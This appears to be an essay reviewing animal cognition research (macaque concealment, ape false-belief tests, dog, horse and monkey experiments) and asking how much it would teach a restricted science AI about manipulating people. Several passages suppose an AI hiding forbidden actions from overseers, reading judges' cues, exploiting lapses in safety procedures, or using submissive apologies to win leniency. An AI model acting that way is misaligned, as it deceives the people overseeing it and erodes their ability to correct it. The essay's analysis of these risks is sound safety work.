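Concealed matings make a better test because researchers can count them. High-ranking male macaques often attack lower-ranking males they catch mating, so couples have good reason to hide. In *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) asked whether macaques hide by getting away from the top male or by getting out of his sight. Macaques could learn to keep away simply from having matings interrupted, but to hide properly behind a screen they must work out what he can see from where he is.

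The researchers put screens in the outdoor enclosures of four captive groups, two of rhesus and two of long-tailed macaques. Most screens moved to a new place each day so that the animals couldn't learn that one spot was safe. One type had peepholes through which a couple could keep watch. They recorded 965 sexual interactions between females and males below the top rank. Only 14 took place near a screen, 6 on the hidden side and 8 in full view of the top male. A large screen that stayed in one group's enclosure for a month attracted one couple out of 25. But when the rhesus macaques mated, both sexes were farther from the top male than at other times.

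The macaques' behavior would count as tactical deception under Byrne and Whiten's definition, but it doesn't require understanding what the top male sees. This doesn't prove that macaques lack such understanding. Long-tailed macaques have shown some in other experiments, but they didn't use it here. An observer who only took notes, without running an experiment, could easily have described a pair slipping away as a plot to deceive the top male.

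### What another chimpanzee has seen

David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase "theory of mind" in 1978, in a paper that asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They showed videos of an actor with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, to Sarah, a chimpanzee raised among people. She chose between photographs and usually picked the one that showed the solution, such as a stick. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she recognized what the actor wanted. But she had often seen people use such objects, and may only have matched pictures that belonged together.

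The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a test of mind reading has to be new to the animal, since otherwise the animal may be repeating something that earned a reward before. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) still uses this standard. Dennett and other commentators also saw that the best test would involve a false belief, because an observer can predict what a well-informed person will do from the facts alone, but has to consider a mistaken person's beliefs to predict what that person will do.

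For the next two decades, chimpanzees did poorly in many experiments. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recall that most of these failures came from tests that required cooperative communication with humans, whereas the promising anecdotes from the wild were about chimpanzees competing with one another. In the wild, chimpanzees rarely help each other find food that only one of them can eat.

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made chimpanzees compete for food. A dominant and a subordinate waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, which held two pieces of food. The dominant took whatever it could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate tended to go for that piece. It did so even when it had to choose before the dominant entered, so it wasn't just avoiding the piece the dominant was heading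 for.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then tested whether chimpanzees take account of what a rival saw earlier. A subordinate always watched an experimenter place a piece of fruit behind one of two barriers. The dominant saw this too, or saw nothing, or saw the fruit in one place before the experimenter moved it to the other. The researchers formed 33 pairs from 12 chimpanzees, and each pair did 16 main trials. The nine subordinates got significantly more fruit when their rivals hadn't seen where it ended up. In a second experiment, subordinates also did better when the dominant that had watched was replaced by one that had seen nothing.

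These results suggest that chimpanzees keep track of who has seen what. They don't show that chimpanzees understand false belief, because a subordinate only had to realize that its rival hadn't seen the food moved the last time. In a third experiment, subordinates didn't consistently choose between fruit that the dominant had seen hidden and fruit that it hadn't. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a change in the competition, which is plausible but also suits their interpretation.

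The successes also have a rival explanation, which philosophers and psychologists call the behavior-rule account. A chimpanzee could learn that a dominant chimpanzee that was present when someone put food behind a barrier will go there, without any idea that the dominant saw or knows anything. The rule connects something visible, the dominant's presence, directly to what happens next. Some such rule could explain almost any result about seeing or knowing. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complain that critics invent rules to fit each experiment, usually without evidence that the animals ever had the chance to learn them.

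### Beliefs that are false

Apes kept failing false-belief tests that required a choice, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants for their 2016 paper, *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They showed apes videos and tracked their eyes. In one video, an actor watched someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the actor was away, the costumed character moved to the other haystack and then left the scene. The actor then came back and walked up the middle, and the researchers recorded which haystack the apes looked at first.

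Forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a video in which an actor wrongly believed that a character was in one of the haystacks. Thirty apes looked at a haystack, and 20 of these looked first at the one where the actor believed the character to be, which could be chance (p = 0.098). In a second video, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the actor wrongly believed the stone to be (p = 0.016). The preference was clear when the results from both videos were combined for the 29 apes that had seen both (p = 0.001).

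A simple rule could still produce this. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) states the rule as "agents search for things where they last saw them". Krupenye and colleagues accept that possibility but think such rules fit poorly with the whole range of ape experiments. The rule also still refers partly to a mental state, since it depends on what the agent saw. A strict version would need to replace "saw" with something observable, such as which way the agent was facing.

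The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed the goggles test to separate the two accounts. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues reported a version with 47 apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some apes learned up close that a cloth barrier was opaque. The others were given a barrier that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through up close. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor went behind the barrier while an object moved and then disappeared. Because the video was identical, apes relying on a rule about the actor's behavior should have looked in the same places whichever barrier they had experienced.

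The groups differed on only one of two measures. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque spent a larger share of their looking time on the box where the actor had last seen the object than the other group did (p = 0.033, 30 apes analyzed). The groups showed no difference in their first looks, the measure behind the 2016 result (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues also mention that other laboratories had trouble repeating the original test in humans, especially the version they used. In a separate test, reported in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found that apes responded to a person's false belief when helping that person. Together these results make it more likely than not that apes have some grasp of false belief, but the evidence is weaker than the papers' titles suggest.

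Monkeys have done worse than apes on tests of false-belief understanding. Krupenye and colleagues cite two looking-time studies in which monkeys seemed to expect a person with a true belief to act on it, but showed no clear expectation when the belief was false. This would fit the view that monkeys can represent what others know but not what they wrongly believe. Yet Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that macaques looked in anticipation of an action based on a false belief, so apes and monkeys may not differ in this ability.

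### Bonobos, chimpanzees and pretend juice

The experiments above measure what apes expect others to do. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether apes use such knowledge to change what a partner does, which is closer to manipulation. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, three male bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A human partner either watched through a window in a barrier or sat behind an opaque barrier, then waited ten seconds before searching. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it. Each bonobo completed 24 trials of each kind. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and sooner when the partner hadn't seen the food being hidden. The odds that they would point were about 70% lower when the partner had seen it.

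Two published replies questioned what this meant. Tauzin notes that the bonobos had learned in earlier trials that they didn't need to point when the partner had watched. With an ignorant partner, an animal that didn't point got food only one time in three, so reward learning could explain the difference in pointing. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning over the test sessions, but the bonobos could have learned earlier. In an earlier experiment with more apes, Tauzin and colleagues found that apes adjusted how they pointed, but not according to what a partner didn't know.

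Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, compare the bonobo to a prisoner who sees a stranger near the key. The prisoner would point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knows. They suggest it would be better to test whether a bonobo is surprised when an ignorant person picks the right one of 50 hiding places on the first try. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, still prefer their own interpretation but agree that their experiment can't rule out the other one.

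Chimpanzees failed a different test in 2025, when two experiments reported in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* found that they didn't use a computer-animated rival's food preferences to decide which prey to go after. The stakes were low, and the preferences may have been hard to notice. The chimpanzees probably didn't fail because they ignore animals on screens altogether, since the 2026 study of virtual animals concluded that chimpanzees treat them as agents.

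In 2026, Bastos and Krupenye reported in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* that the bonobo Kanzi could point out where imaginary juice was after a person pretended to pour it. Keeping track of something unreal is part of understanding a false belief. But Kanzi was not a typical bonobo, because he had learned to communicate with symbols. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* (2025) tested only Kanzi, because the researchers had stopped training four other bonobos for lack of time and progress. The psychologist Paul Harris said in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that comparing Kanzi with a two-year-old, who invents pretend games as well as following them, would be a big leap.

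### Politics without speech

Someone who had read all of this research and nothing about people could draw up a decent list of tactics. It would include allying with whoever needs help most, doing a favor shortly before asking for one, and making up with opponents. It would also include looking harmless until it is too late for the target to react, and acting where those who would object can't see or reach. Most of these tactics work on people, as a reader who accepted common descent would expect, since the human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six or seven million years ago.

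The details would be less reliable. Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, but bonobo females often outrank males by forming coalitions against them. Without human data, a reader couldn't tell which of the two species people resemble more, or whether they resemble either.

Much of the list may also not depend on primates. McNally and Jackson's model uses benefits, costs and probabilities, and would apply equally well to companies or computer programs. A system trained only on mathematics could derive it, along with Yeroen's advantage as the ally both sides need. If developers removed every primate paper, a capable science AI might still work out much of the strategy, but it would lose the evidence that animals closely related to people behave this way.

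The largest gap in primate research as a guide to human deception is language. A chimpanzee can hide food, a facial expression or a stone, but it can't lie about last year's accounts or promise something for next spring. Oesch reviews evidence that older children often tell white lies to spare someone's feelings, a kind of deception that nobody has documented in other primates. Oesch also cites a survey of over 1,000 Americans, who told fewer than two lies a day on average, with 5% of them telling half of all the lies. Primate research can't show that people mostly tell the truth and expect it from others, which a manipulator would want to know. Because chimpanzees don't argue, it also can't show what makes an argument persuasive.

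Primate politics also lacks institutions. The chimpanzee Yeroen had to back Nikkie in person, whereas a human swindler can pose as a bank or a court by copying its letterhead. A reader of animal research couldn't learn what a particular society expects of its members, either. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) lists animal customs that may be social norms, such as immigrant chimpanzees adopting their new group's tool material even when it works less well. For most of these customs, nobody knows whether animals that break them suffer for it. Andrews and colleagues think that rules put into words are probably unique to humans. A reader could infer that people have local customs and tend to follow them, but not that a guest should bring wine in one country and take off their shoes in another.

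The dispute over theory of mind matters less for safety than for psychology. Macaques conceal their matings by keeping their distance from the top male, whether or not they understand what he sees. An AI could likewise learn from its rewards to do forbidden things only where its overseers don't look, without any concept of belief. The concept would help with the harder task of persuading an overseer of something false. The ape papers explain the concept, with examples and the age at which children acquire it, and would do so even if every ape had failed the test.

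## Experiments on dogs and other animals that use a human as the stimulus

In several of the ape experiments, the apes had to work out what a person knew or believed. Experiments on dogs, cats, horses and goats also usually test how the animal responds to a person, who may point, look, smile, speak, withhold food or give it wrong information. Christian Nawroth and colleagues reported in 2018, for example, that goats preferred photographs of smiling people to photographs of angry ones. In 2020, Tasmin Humphrey and colleagues found that cats were more likely to approach a stranger who had blinked at them slowly. Unlike a paper about wasps, a paper about slow blinking has to describe human behavior as well, including how a person blinks at a cat.

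Most of this research reveals little about people, although it looks riskier for a restricted science AI to learn from than research on rats. In a typical study, a person performs a short script and researchers record only what the animal does. The risk is greater when researchers also measure the person, for example with a questionnaire or a hormone test, because such a study is human psychology even if it appears in a journal about animals.

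### One protocol, line by line

The "unwilling versus unable" test asks whether an animal can tell a person who won't give it food from one who can't. Psychologists have also used it with human infants. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, ran it with 51 pet dogs. Each dog faced an experimenter through a transparent partition with a gap in the middle, and had already learned that it could walk around the partition. The procedure went as follows:

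| What the experimenter did | What a reader could learn about people |
|---|---|
| Passed the dog five rewards in a row through the gap | Someone who has just been generous will probably continue |
| Moved a reward to the gap, snatched it back, said "ha-ha!" and put it down in front of herself | People sometimes offer things only to withhold them, and may laugh about it |
| Dropped the reward just before the gap and said "oops!" | People fail by accident, and tell others that they didn't mean to |
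| Pushed the reward against a closed gap, said "oh!" and put it down | People keep trying when something stops them, and show surprise |
| Turned away and looked at a coding sheet for five seconds | Someone who is reading has probably stopped watching |

The table links particular sounds to particular intentions, which nothing in the research on lever pressing does, although small children know all of this and nobody could manipulate an adult with it. In the third row, the experimenter dropped the food on purpose and said "oops!" to make it look like an accident, so the protocol also describes how to fake clumsiness.

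The researchers measured how long each dog waited before walking around the partition to the food. If the dogs had treated the three situations alike, each would have taken up about a third of a dog's total waiting time. Teasing took up 43%, clumsiness 32% and the closed gap 25%. Schünemann and colleagues had predicted that dogs would wait longest when someone had deliberately kept food from them. But the dogs may have associated "ha-ha!" or its tone with getting nothing. The experimenter also knew which part she was playing and may have given other cues.

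In *Unwilling or unable?* (2023), Völter, Lonardo and colleagues removed the exclamations by having the experimenters stay silent and keep a neutral expression. The 96 dogs couldn't get around the barrier. They spent more time away from it, and more time sitting or lying down, when the experimenter teased them than when she fumbled, so the exclamations can't be the whole explanation. But in the first of the two experiments, the dogs spent even more time away when a panel blocked the feeding holes, although the experimenter was still trying to feed them. The dogs may have been judging their chances of getting food more than the person's intentions.

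In the second experiment, one woman played the teaser and another the fumbler. When the dogs could approach either woman afterward, 47% went to the fumbler first, which is no better than chance. The dogs showed no sign of avoiding the teaser, whatever they had noticed about her behavior.

Other researchers have run versions of the test with chimpanzees, capuchins, horses, Tonkean macaques and grey parrots. The human's role hardly changes between versions, so an AI that read all of these papers would learn little more about people than from reading one.

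### Pointing at cups

Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, a discovery that helped start modern dog research. Researchers still disagree about whether dogs understand pointing as communication or have only learned that food tends to be near human hands. *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) tested 704 dogs at 20 sites and analyzed the 455 that met its criteria. The experimenter hid food under one of two cups, slid the cups a meter apart, and pointed for two seconds at the cup with the food, using the arm farther from it. In eight trials, the experimenter first made eye contact and spoke to the dog in a high-pitched voice. In another eight, the experimenter looked down and cleared their throat.

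In the large study, dogs chose correctly 53% of the time with eye contact and speech, and 52% without. Guessing would give 50%, so the average dog was right about 4.2 times in eight instead of 4. A pilot study with 61 dogs had found 60% and 53%, which seemed to support the idea that dogs understand pointing as communication. In an earlier experiment, 26 dogs had chosen correctly about 72% of the time when the experimenter also looked back and forth between the dog and the cup. Because the dogs in the large study barely followed either version of the gesture, it can't show why dogs follow pointing when they do. It also doesn't show that dogs can't follow pointing, since its brief gesture may have been unusually hard to notice.

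Dogs may also take pointing as an order. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* reviews evidence for this, including a study in which dogs followed children's pointing as often as adults' and ignored both when they had better information. *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* reports that shelter dogs and others with less human contact do relatively poorly. A dog's response therefore partly reflects how people have treated it, because dogs could learn to follow a finger only if people often point at things dogs want. In principle, an AI could use dogs' responses to infer how people behave, but with a success rate of 53%, it couldn't infer much.

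The protocol in the ManyDogs study told handlers to close their eyes while the experimenter hid the food and pointed, so that they wouldn't cue the dogs. Near the end of the study, the organizers discovered that handlers at 12 of the 20 sites had kept their eyes open, even though every site had submitted training videos and received feedback. The mistake made no detectable difference to the dogs, but it is the study's most useful fact about people, because it shows that trained researchers can overlook a precaution against their own influence for months. Knowing this might help someone who is trying to get around a safety procedure.

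### Matching faces to voices

Trösch, Cuzol and colleagues (2019), in *Horses Categorize Human Emotions Cross-Modally Based on Facial Expression and Non-Verbal Vocalizations*, tested whether horses match human facial expressions of emotion with the corresponding voices. They showed 34 mares two videos of a woman's face side by side, one joyful and one angry, while a loudspeaker played a joyful or angry voice. The mares looked longer at the face that didn't match the voice. Their heart rates also peaked higher when the voice was angry.

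Dogs and monkeys in similar experiments have looked longer at the matching face. Trösch and colleagues suggest that the mismatch surprised the horses. *Cross-modal perception of human emotion in domestic horses (Equus caballus)* (Nakamura, Takimoto-Inose and Hasegawa, 2018) supports this explanation with a different method. Horses saw a face and then heard a voice, and they looked toward the screen sooner when the two didn't match. The explanation could be right, but a theory that counts either preference as recognition is hard to refute. The mares in the 2019 study also saw only one pair of faces and heard only one pair of voices, so their preference might not hold for other people's expressions. *Horses cross-modally recognize women and men* (Gouyet, Ringhofer and colleagues, 2023) used paired videos to test whether horses also match voices to faces by sex.

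These studies contain more human psychology than the pointing studies, because researchers need to know that their stimuli show the right emotion. The videos shown to the horses came from a database of facial expressions that 168 people had judged. Those people recognized the joyful face 98% of the time and the angry one 95%. Another 20 people had judged the voices. A system trained on the images and ratings from such a database could learn which facial movements people read as joy or anger, and generate similar expressions. The horse paper gives only the percentages and the file names, so a developer could include the paper in the training data and leave out the database.

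Researchers have tested more emotions on dogs. *Dog brain representations of human facial expressions* cites behavioral studies in which dogs distinguished happy human faces from angry, fearful, sad and disgusted ones. Again, the new information is mostly about dogs, since people already agree on what a happy face looks like.

### What the person can see, and bad advice

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, gave 32 dogs a version of the goggles test, which had produced mixed results with apes. The dogs learned up close that one of two tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one, then moved to where they couldn't see the screens. The experimenter called the dog's name, looked surprised, and stared into one of the tunnels toward a bucket on the dog's side. The dogs looked first toward that side in 60% of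 trials, but it made no significant difference whether the experimenter could see the bucket.

In a second experiment, the experimenter forbade 60 other dogs to take two treats and then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. A dog that used its own experience of the screens should have taken the treat behind the opaque one first. The dogs showed no such preference, although they took longer to steal a treat when the experimenter was behind the curtain than when she had left the room.

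Most of the dogs remembered which tunnel was which. In a check before the first test, 23 of the 32 went straight to the transparent screen when they wanted to watch the experimenter themselves. But they had little reason to choose carefully in the stealing test, because nobody stopped them and they could eat both treats. The study is good evidence that dogs don't readily apply their own experience to a person, though it doesn't prove that they can't. A reader would learn the same amount about people whether the dogs passed or failed, because any description of the protocol has to include what the experimenter could see.

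In some experiments, a human misleads the dog. *Popperian Dogs* describes a test in which 260 dogs saw food moved from one bucket to another before a human informant recommended the empty one. The informant had either seen the move and was lying, or had missed it and was mistaken. According to *Canine perspective-taking*, most dogs didn't follow the bad advice, but more did when the informant was mistaken than when the informant was lying. The dogs evidently noticed some difference between the two informants, but it isn't clear how they interpreted it, since a dog that understood the mistake also had good reason to ignore the advice.

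Researchers then gave children a similar test in *Investigating belief understanding in children in a nonverbal ambiguous displacement and communication setting*. That paper cites an earlier experiment in which five-year-olds ignored advice from an adult who hadn't seen where the reward went, while younger children and apes did not. A system could find this information about human trust by following the references from a dog paper.

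Dogs also keep track of who has misled them. *Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant* notes that dogs soon stop following an unreliable person's pointing but still follow a newcomer's. Children, too, are selective about whom they trust. A manipulator would probably have guessed this already and would want to know how to win back lost trust, which these experiments don't test.

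### Human actors for monkeys

Researchers often use human actors with primates too, even when they want to know how the animals understand one another. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested 60 rhesus and 40 Barbary macaques. They used a human demonstrator because it is hard to get a monkey to perform the same action on cue. The monkeys lived in free-roaming social groups on an island off Puerto Rico and in a forest park in England, and the researchers walked around with their equipment until they found the right monkey sitting calmly.

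In one task, the demonstrator looked up or down. The monkeys looked up in 37.5% of trials when she looked up and in 14% when she looked down. In another, she watched a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes and then reached into either that box or the empty one. The monkeys watched for an average of 4.0 seconds when she reached into the empty box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the right one, as if her mistake had surprised them. In the last social task, she reached for one of two objects, which then swapped places. The monkeys looked slightly longer when she next reached for the other object, but this difference was clear only when both species were combined.

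A reader could learn from these scripts that people look for things where they last saw them and still want the same object after it moves. Both are equally true of a monkey or a well-designed robot. The experiment uses a person for convenience, and the paper reveals less about people than the horse study, which used rated faces.

### Studies whose real subjects are people

Early in the 20th century, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that when asked to tap out a written number, Hans was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if the questioner didn't. Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when their heads jerked up very slightly as he reached the right number.

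Pfungst then took the horse's place. He asked people to think of a number and tapped with his hand until he saw them move. All but two of the 25 people he tested revealed their number this way, apparently without realizing it. The experiment involved no animal, and its result is the sort of fact that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, because a system could use it to work out which answer its judges expect.

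Modern researchers guard against such cues by having owners close their eyes or wear blindfolds. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes a pointing study that tested for cueing by giving owners different beliefs about the experiment's purpose. The researchers didn't try to record the owners' behavior, partly because dogs might pick up cues, including touch, that a human observer would miss. The ManyDogs researchers cite this kind of work as evidence that accidental cueing influences pointing tests less reliably than people often assume.

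Expectations had a clearer effect on professional dog handlers. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 teams of handlers and detection dogs search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, so any alert was a false alarm. They told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent in some searches. The teams produced 225 alerts, and in the searches with a marker, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. The dogs may have responded to their handlers, or the handlers may have seen alerts that didn't happen. Either way, the researchers' false statement changed what trained professionals reported.

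Alexandra Horowitz's 2009 study of the "guilty look" is also largely about people. Many owners say their dogs look guilty after doing something wrong, with lowered ears and averted eyes. In the study, 14 owners each forbade their dog to eat a treat, then left the room. While the owner was away, the dog either ate the treat or had no chance to, and Horowitz sometimes misinformed the owner about what had happened. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and scolding had the strongest effect on dogs that hadn't eaten it.

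Fourteen dogs is a small sample, and Horowitz didn't test whether owners could detect a misdeed before they scolded. Ljerka Ostojić, Mladenka Tkalčić and Nicola Clayton tested this in 2015 and found that owners judging by how their dog greeted them did no better than chance. In a 2012 survey by Julie Hecht and colleagues, many owners said that a guilty look makes them scold the dog less. Together, these studies suggest that people mistake submission for remorse and become more lenient because of it. People could make the same mistake with a chatbot that apologizes whenever they sound annoyed, and become more lenient toward it.

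Owners misjudge other traits as well. *Canine Research and the Many Dogs Project* describes a replication in which owners were poor at predicting how impulsively their dogs would behave in a test, contrary to an earlier study. But Schirmer, Seow and Penney (2013), in *Humans Process Dog and Human Facial Affect in Similar Ways*, found that even people with no experience of dogs could tell better than chance whether a photographed dog was playing or had been left alone. Although the dogs were only photographed, an AI could learn from this study how people interpret faces.

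### Measuring the owner

In a 2015 study, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants, in both dogs and their owners. They collected urine from 30 dogs and their owners before and after each pair spent half an hour together. Oxytocin rose more in owners whose dogs gazed at them for longer. Tame wolves rarely gazed at their handlers, and the researchers saw no similar effect in those pairs. In another experiment, they gave 27 dogs a nasal spray of oxytocin or salt water. Female dogs that received oxytocin looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin then rose. The researchers concluded that gaze and oxytocin reinforce each other, and that dogs had come to share a bonding mechanism that people use with one another.

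Published commentaries by Sylvain Fiset and Vickie Plourde, and by Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues, questioned the study. The comparison with wolves is weak evidence about domestication, because the wolves hadn't lived as household pets. The spray had no such effect in male dogs, which a general theory of the bond between dogs and people would need to explain. Hormone levels in urine are also only an indirect guide to what happens in the brain. The loop is therefore plausible but thinly supported. The study still matters for a restricted science AI, because half the measurements describe people and its conclusion is that a steady gaze can make a person feel attached.

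Questionnaires provide far more data about owners. In 2018, Nicholas Dodman and colleagues published a survey of 1,564 dog owners that measured the owners' personality and mood and their dogs' behavior. Owners who scored lower on agreeableness or emotional stability tended to have dogs with somewhat more behavior problems. Men used harsh training methods more often than women did, and men with moderate depression used them slightly more than other men. Therese Rehn and colleagues found in 2017 that how dogs sought support under stress was related to their owners' attachment style, meaning how secure the owners felt in close relationships.

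These links are too weak to reveal much about any one owner. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would mean that a dog's behavior accounts for only 4% of the variation in its owner's personality. The links also don't show whether the owner influences the dog or the dog influences the owner, since a difficult dog could make its owner irritable. The conclusions about how people err, such as that they see what they have been told to expect, are probably more useful to a manipulator. They can be stated in a sentence, and they apply to almost everyone, so the manipulator doesn't need anyone's personality scores.

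Developers can't sort this material just by accepting or rejecting whole studies. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) provides 210 variables on the 704 dogs. Many describe the dogs, including which cup they chose, while others record the owner's gender, age and type of community, and how often the owner gestures to the dog. The dataset omits the owners' free-text answers to protect their anonymity. A developer could delete the remaining columns about owners and still reproduce the comparison between the two kinds of pointing. But they couldn't use the edited data to test whether dogs follow pointing better when their owners gesture more, which would help explain how dogs learn.

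## What animal behavior papers say about people

A paper about an animal experiment often contains more information about people than its data do, because the researchers explain why the result matters. A human-relevance statement is a passage about what an animal finding means for people. If most leakage comes from these statements, developers could admit much of this research after deleting a few sentences from each paper. That assumption is largely right for studies of learning and choice, where the animal data don't show which findings also hold for people. But some papers also report experiments on people, and researchers often choose their questions about animals because they are interested in people.

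### From the title to the reference list

Many titles don't mention the animal. Migeon (2014), in *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species*, checked more than 1,000 biology articles and found the species missing from the title at least half the time. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, found that 218 of 623 papers on Alzheimer's research in mice didn't mention mice in the title. They point out that readers of biomedical research assume the subjects were human unless told otherwise. A restricted science AI could make the same assumption and mistake facts about mice for facts about people, adding errors as well as knowledge to its model of humans.

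Introductions are more reliable, because researchers usually cite human studies there. In *Understanding others' preferences*, Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues (2024) tested whether apes and children take account of what a competitor likes to eat. Their introduction describes a well-known experiment in which 18-month-olds understood that an adult who grimaced at crackers would rather have broccoli, even though most of the children preferred crackers. They also explain that some Pacific societies consider it inappropriate to speculate about what others think or feel. Their reference list includes a meta-analysis of how children come to understand false beliefs, so readers could still find evidence about people if the introduction were deleted.

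The methods in an animal paper can show that a task began as a test for people. In one common experiment, rats dig for food in bowls that differ in smell, texture and filling. They first learn which smell marks the food, and later have to ignore smell and go by texture. Macrì and Richter (2015), in *The Snark was a Boojum*, trace this task to the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by one rule, such as color, and then has to switch to another, such as number. A reader who sees the human test named learns that psychologists measure how well people give up an old rule.

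Researchers tend to save speculation about people for the discussion section, but the funding statement can also show how a study relates to people. If a study of rats choosing between levers was funded by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, a reader can infer that the choice has something to do with addiction, whether or not the researchers mention it.

### An abstract with the people removed

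The following abstract is invented, and so are its results. The statements about people are in bold.

> **People who gamble often bet again quickly after a loss, a habit called chasing. To model this habit,** we gave 24 rats a choice between a lever that always delivered two pellets and one that delivered eight pellets on one press in five and otherwise nothing. After an unrewarded press of the risky lever, rats chose it again 61% of the time, compared with 44% after a rewarded press. A ten-second pause between choices removed the difference. **Enforced pauses might also help people stop chasing losses on slot machines.**

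Deleting the bold text leaves this:

> We gave 24 rats a choice between a lever that always delivered two pellets and one that delivered eight pellets on one press in five and otherwise nothing. After an unrewarded press of the risky lever, rats chose it again 61% of the time, compared with 44% after a rewarded press. A ten-second pause between choices removed the difference.

The deletion removes 30 of the abstract's 89 words but none of the results, so a biologist could still repeat the experiment. But the reader no longer learns that people gamble, that they chase losses, or that a slot machine is the human counterpart of the risky lever. The slot machine comparison is the hardest of these to infer from rat data. The abstract's final sentence could also be misused, because it recommends pauses to protect gamblers, and a casino could conclude from it that its machines should never pause.

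A short statement about people in an animal behavior paper can be strong evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, finding a bias in rats raised the probability that people have it to 0.5, and finding it in mice too added almost nothing. Suppose the rat paper also states that people have the bias, and that researchers are nine times as likely to write this when it is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A hedged statement, such as that the result "may extend to humans", is much weaker evidence. If researchers are only one and a half times as likely to write it when people have the bias as when they don't, the probability rises to 0.6. It can still help the reader decide which human behavior to compare with the rat's.

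### Papers that test people too

Some papers include human data. Kaminski and colleagues gave the same task to 25 apes and to 71 children aged 5 to 11, from a German city, a Samoan village and a traditionally seminomadic community in Namibia. Each participant watched an adult competitor choose repeatedly between the participant's favorite food and least favorite food. The experimenter then put a piece of each under separate cups, and a third food, which the participant liked moderately, under a cup that only the participant could reach. The competitor chose first, out of the participant's sight. If the competitor shared the participant's preference, the favorite was probably gone by the participant's turn.

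The children took the competitor's taste into account. When the competitor shared their taste, they chose the safe third cup in 60% to 80% of trials, depending on the society, compared with 18% to 33% when the competitor had the opposite taste. All four species of ape mostly went for their favorite food whichever taste the competitor had. The apes may have found it hard to resist a favorite food or to think about a human's tastes, though Kaminski and colleagues give reasons to doubt both explanations. The ape sample was small, with ten chimpanzees and five each of bonobos, gorillas and orangutans.

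The children's results show that people consider what their competitors like. Someone who read only the ape results might well guess the opposite. The children's results are better evidence about people than anything researchers write in a discussion. Deleting them would also harm the biology, because if nobody had solved the task, a reader couldn't tell whether the apes lacked an ability or the experiment was too confusing.

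Some journals also mix human and animal research. The *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, founded in 1958, publishes research in Skinner's tradition. According to *Pigeon in a Box*, pigeons made up 70.5% of its subjects in 1974, but people have been its most common subjects since 2015. *I'm Not Like the Others* (Fernandez and Lattal, 2025) suggests that costs, regulation and shrinking funds for basic animal research may explain part of the change. A developer who included the journal as a source on animal learning would also include a good deal of human psychology.

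### Despair, jealousy and personality

Some words researchers use for animals also imply things about people. In 1977, Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced the forced swim test, in which a rodent can't escape a container of water and eventually stops swimming. They called this immobility "behavioral despair". Researchers still use the test to study depression, often together with the tail suspension test, in which a mouse hangs upside down and eventually stops struggling.

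*Computational modeling reveals cognitive processes in simple rodent depression tests* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) described the same behavior as learning from consequences. Li and colleagues used software to record each mouse's behavior in two-second steps, and they compared eight reinforcement learning models. A version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in which sensitivity to consequences changed during the test fitted the swimming best. A different model, in which surprise changes the speed of learning, fitted the struggling best. They concluded that the two tests involve partly different processes, so researchers shouldn't treat one as a check on the other.

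That conclusion is less certain than the models' good fit makes it seem. The software's measurements of immobility agreed well with those of human observers in the tail test (a correlation of 0.82) but only modestly in the swim test (0.41), so some of the difference between the tests could come from measurement error. A successful learning model also doesn't rule out that a mouse feels despair.

The new description would still tell a restricted science AI less about people, because a mouse that stops swimming after learning that it won't get out of the water that way need not remind anyone of a depressed patient. But although Li and colleagues replaced the explanation of the behavior, they kept the word "depression" in their title and tested stressed mice to understand the human illness.

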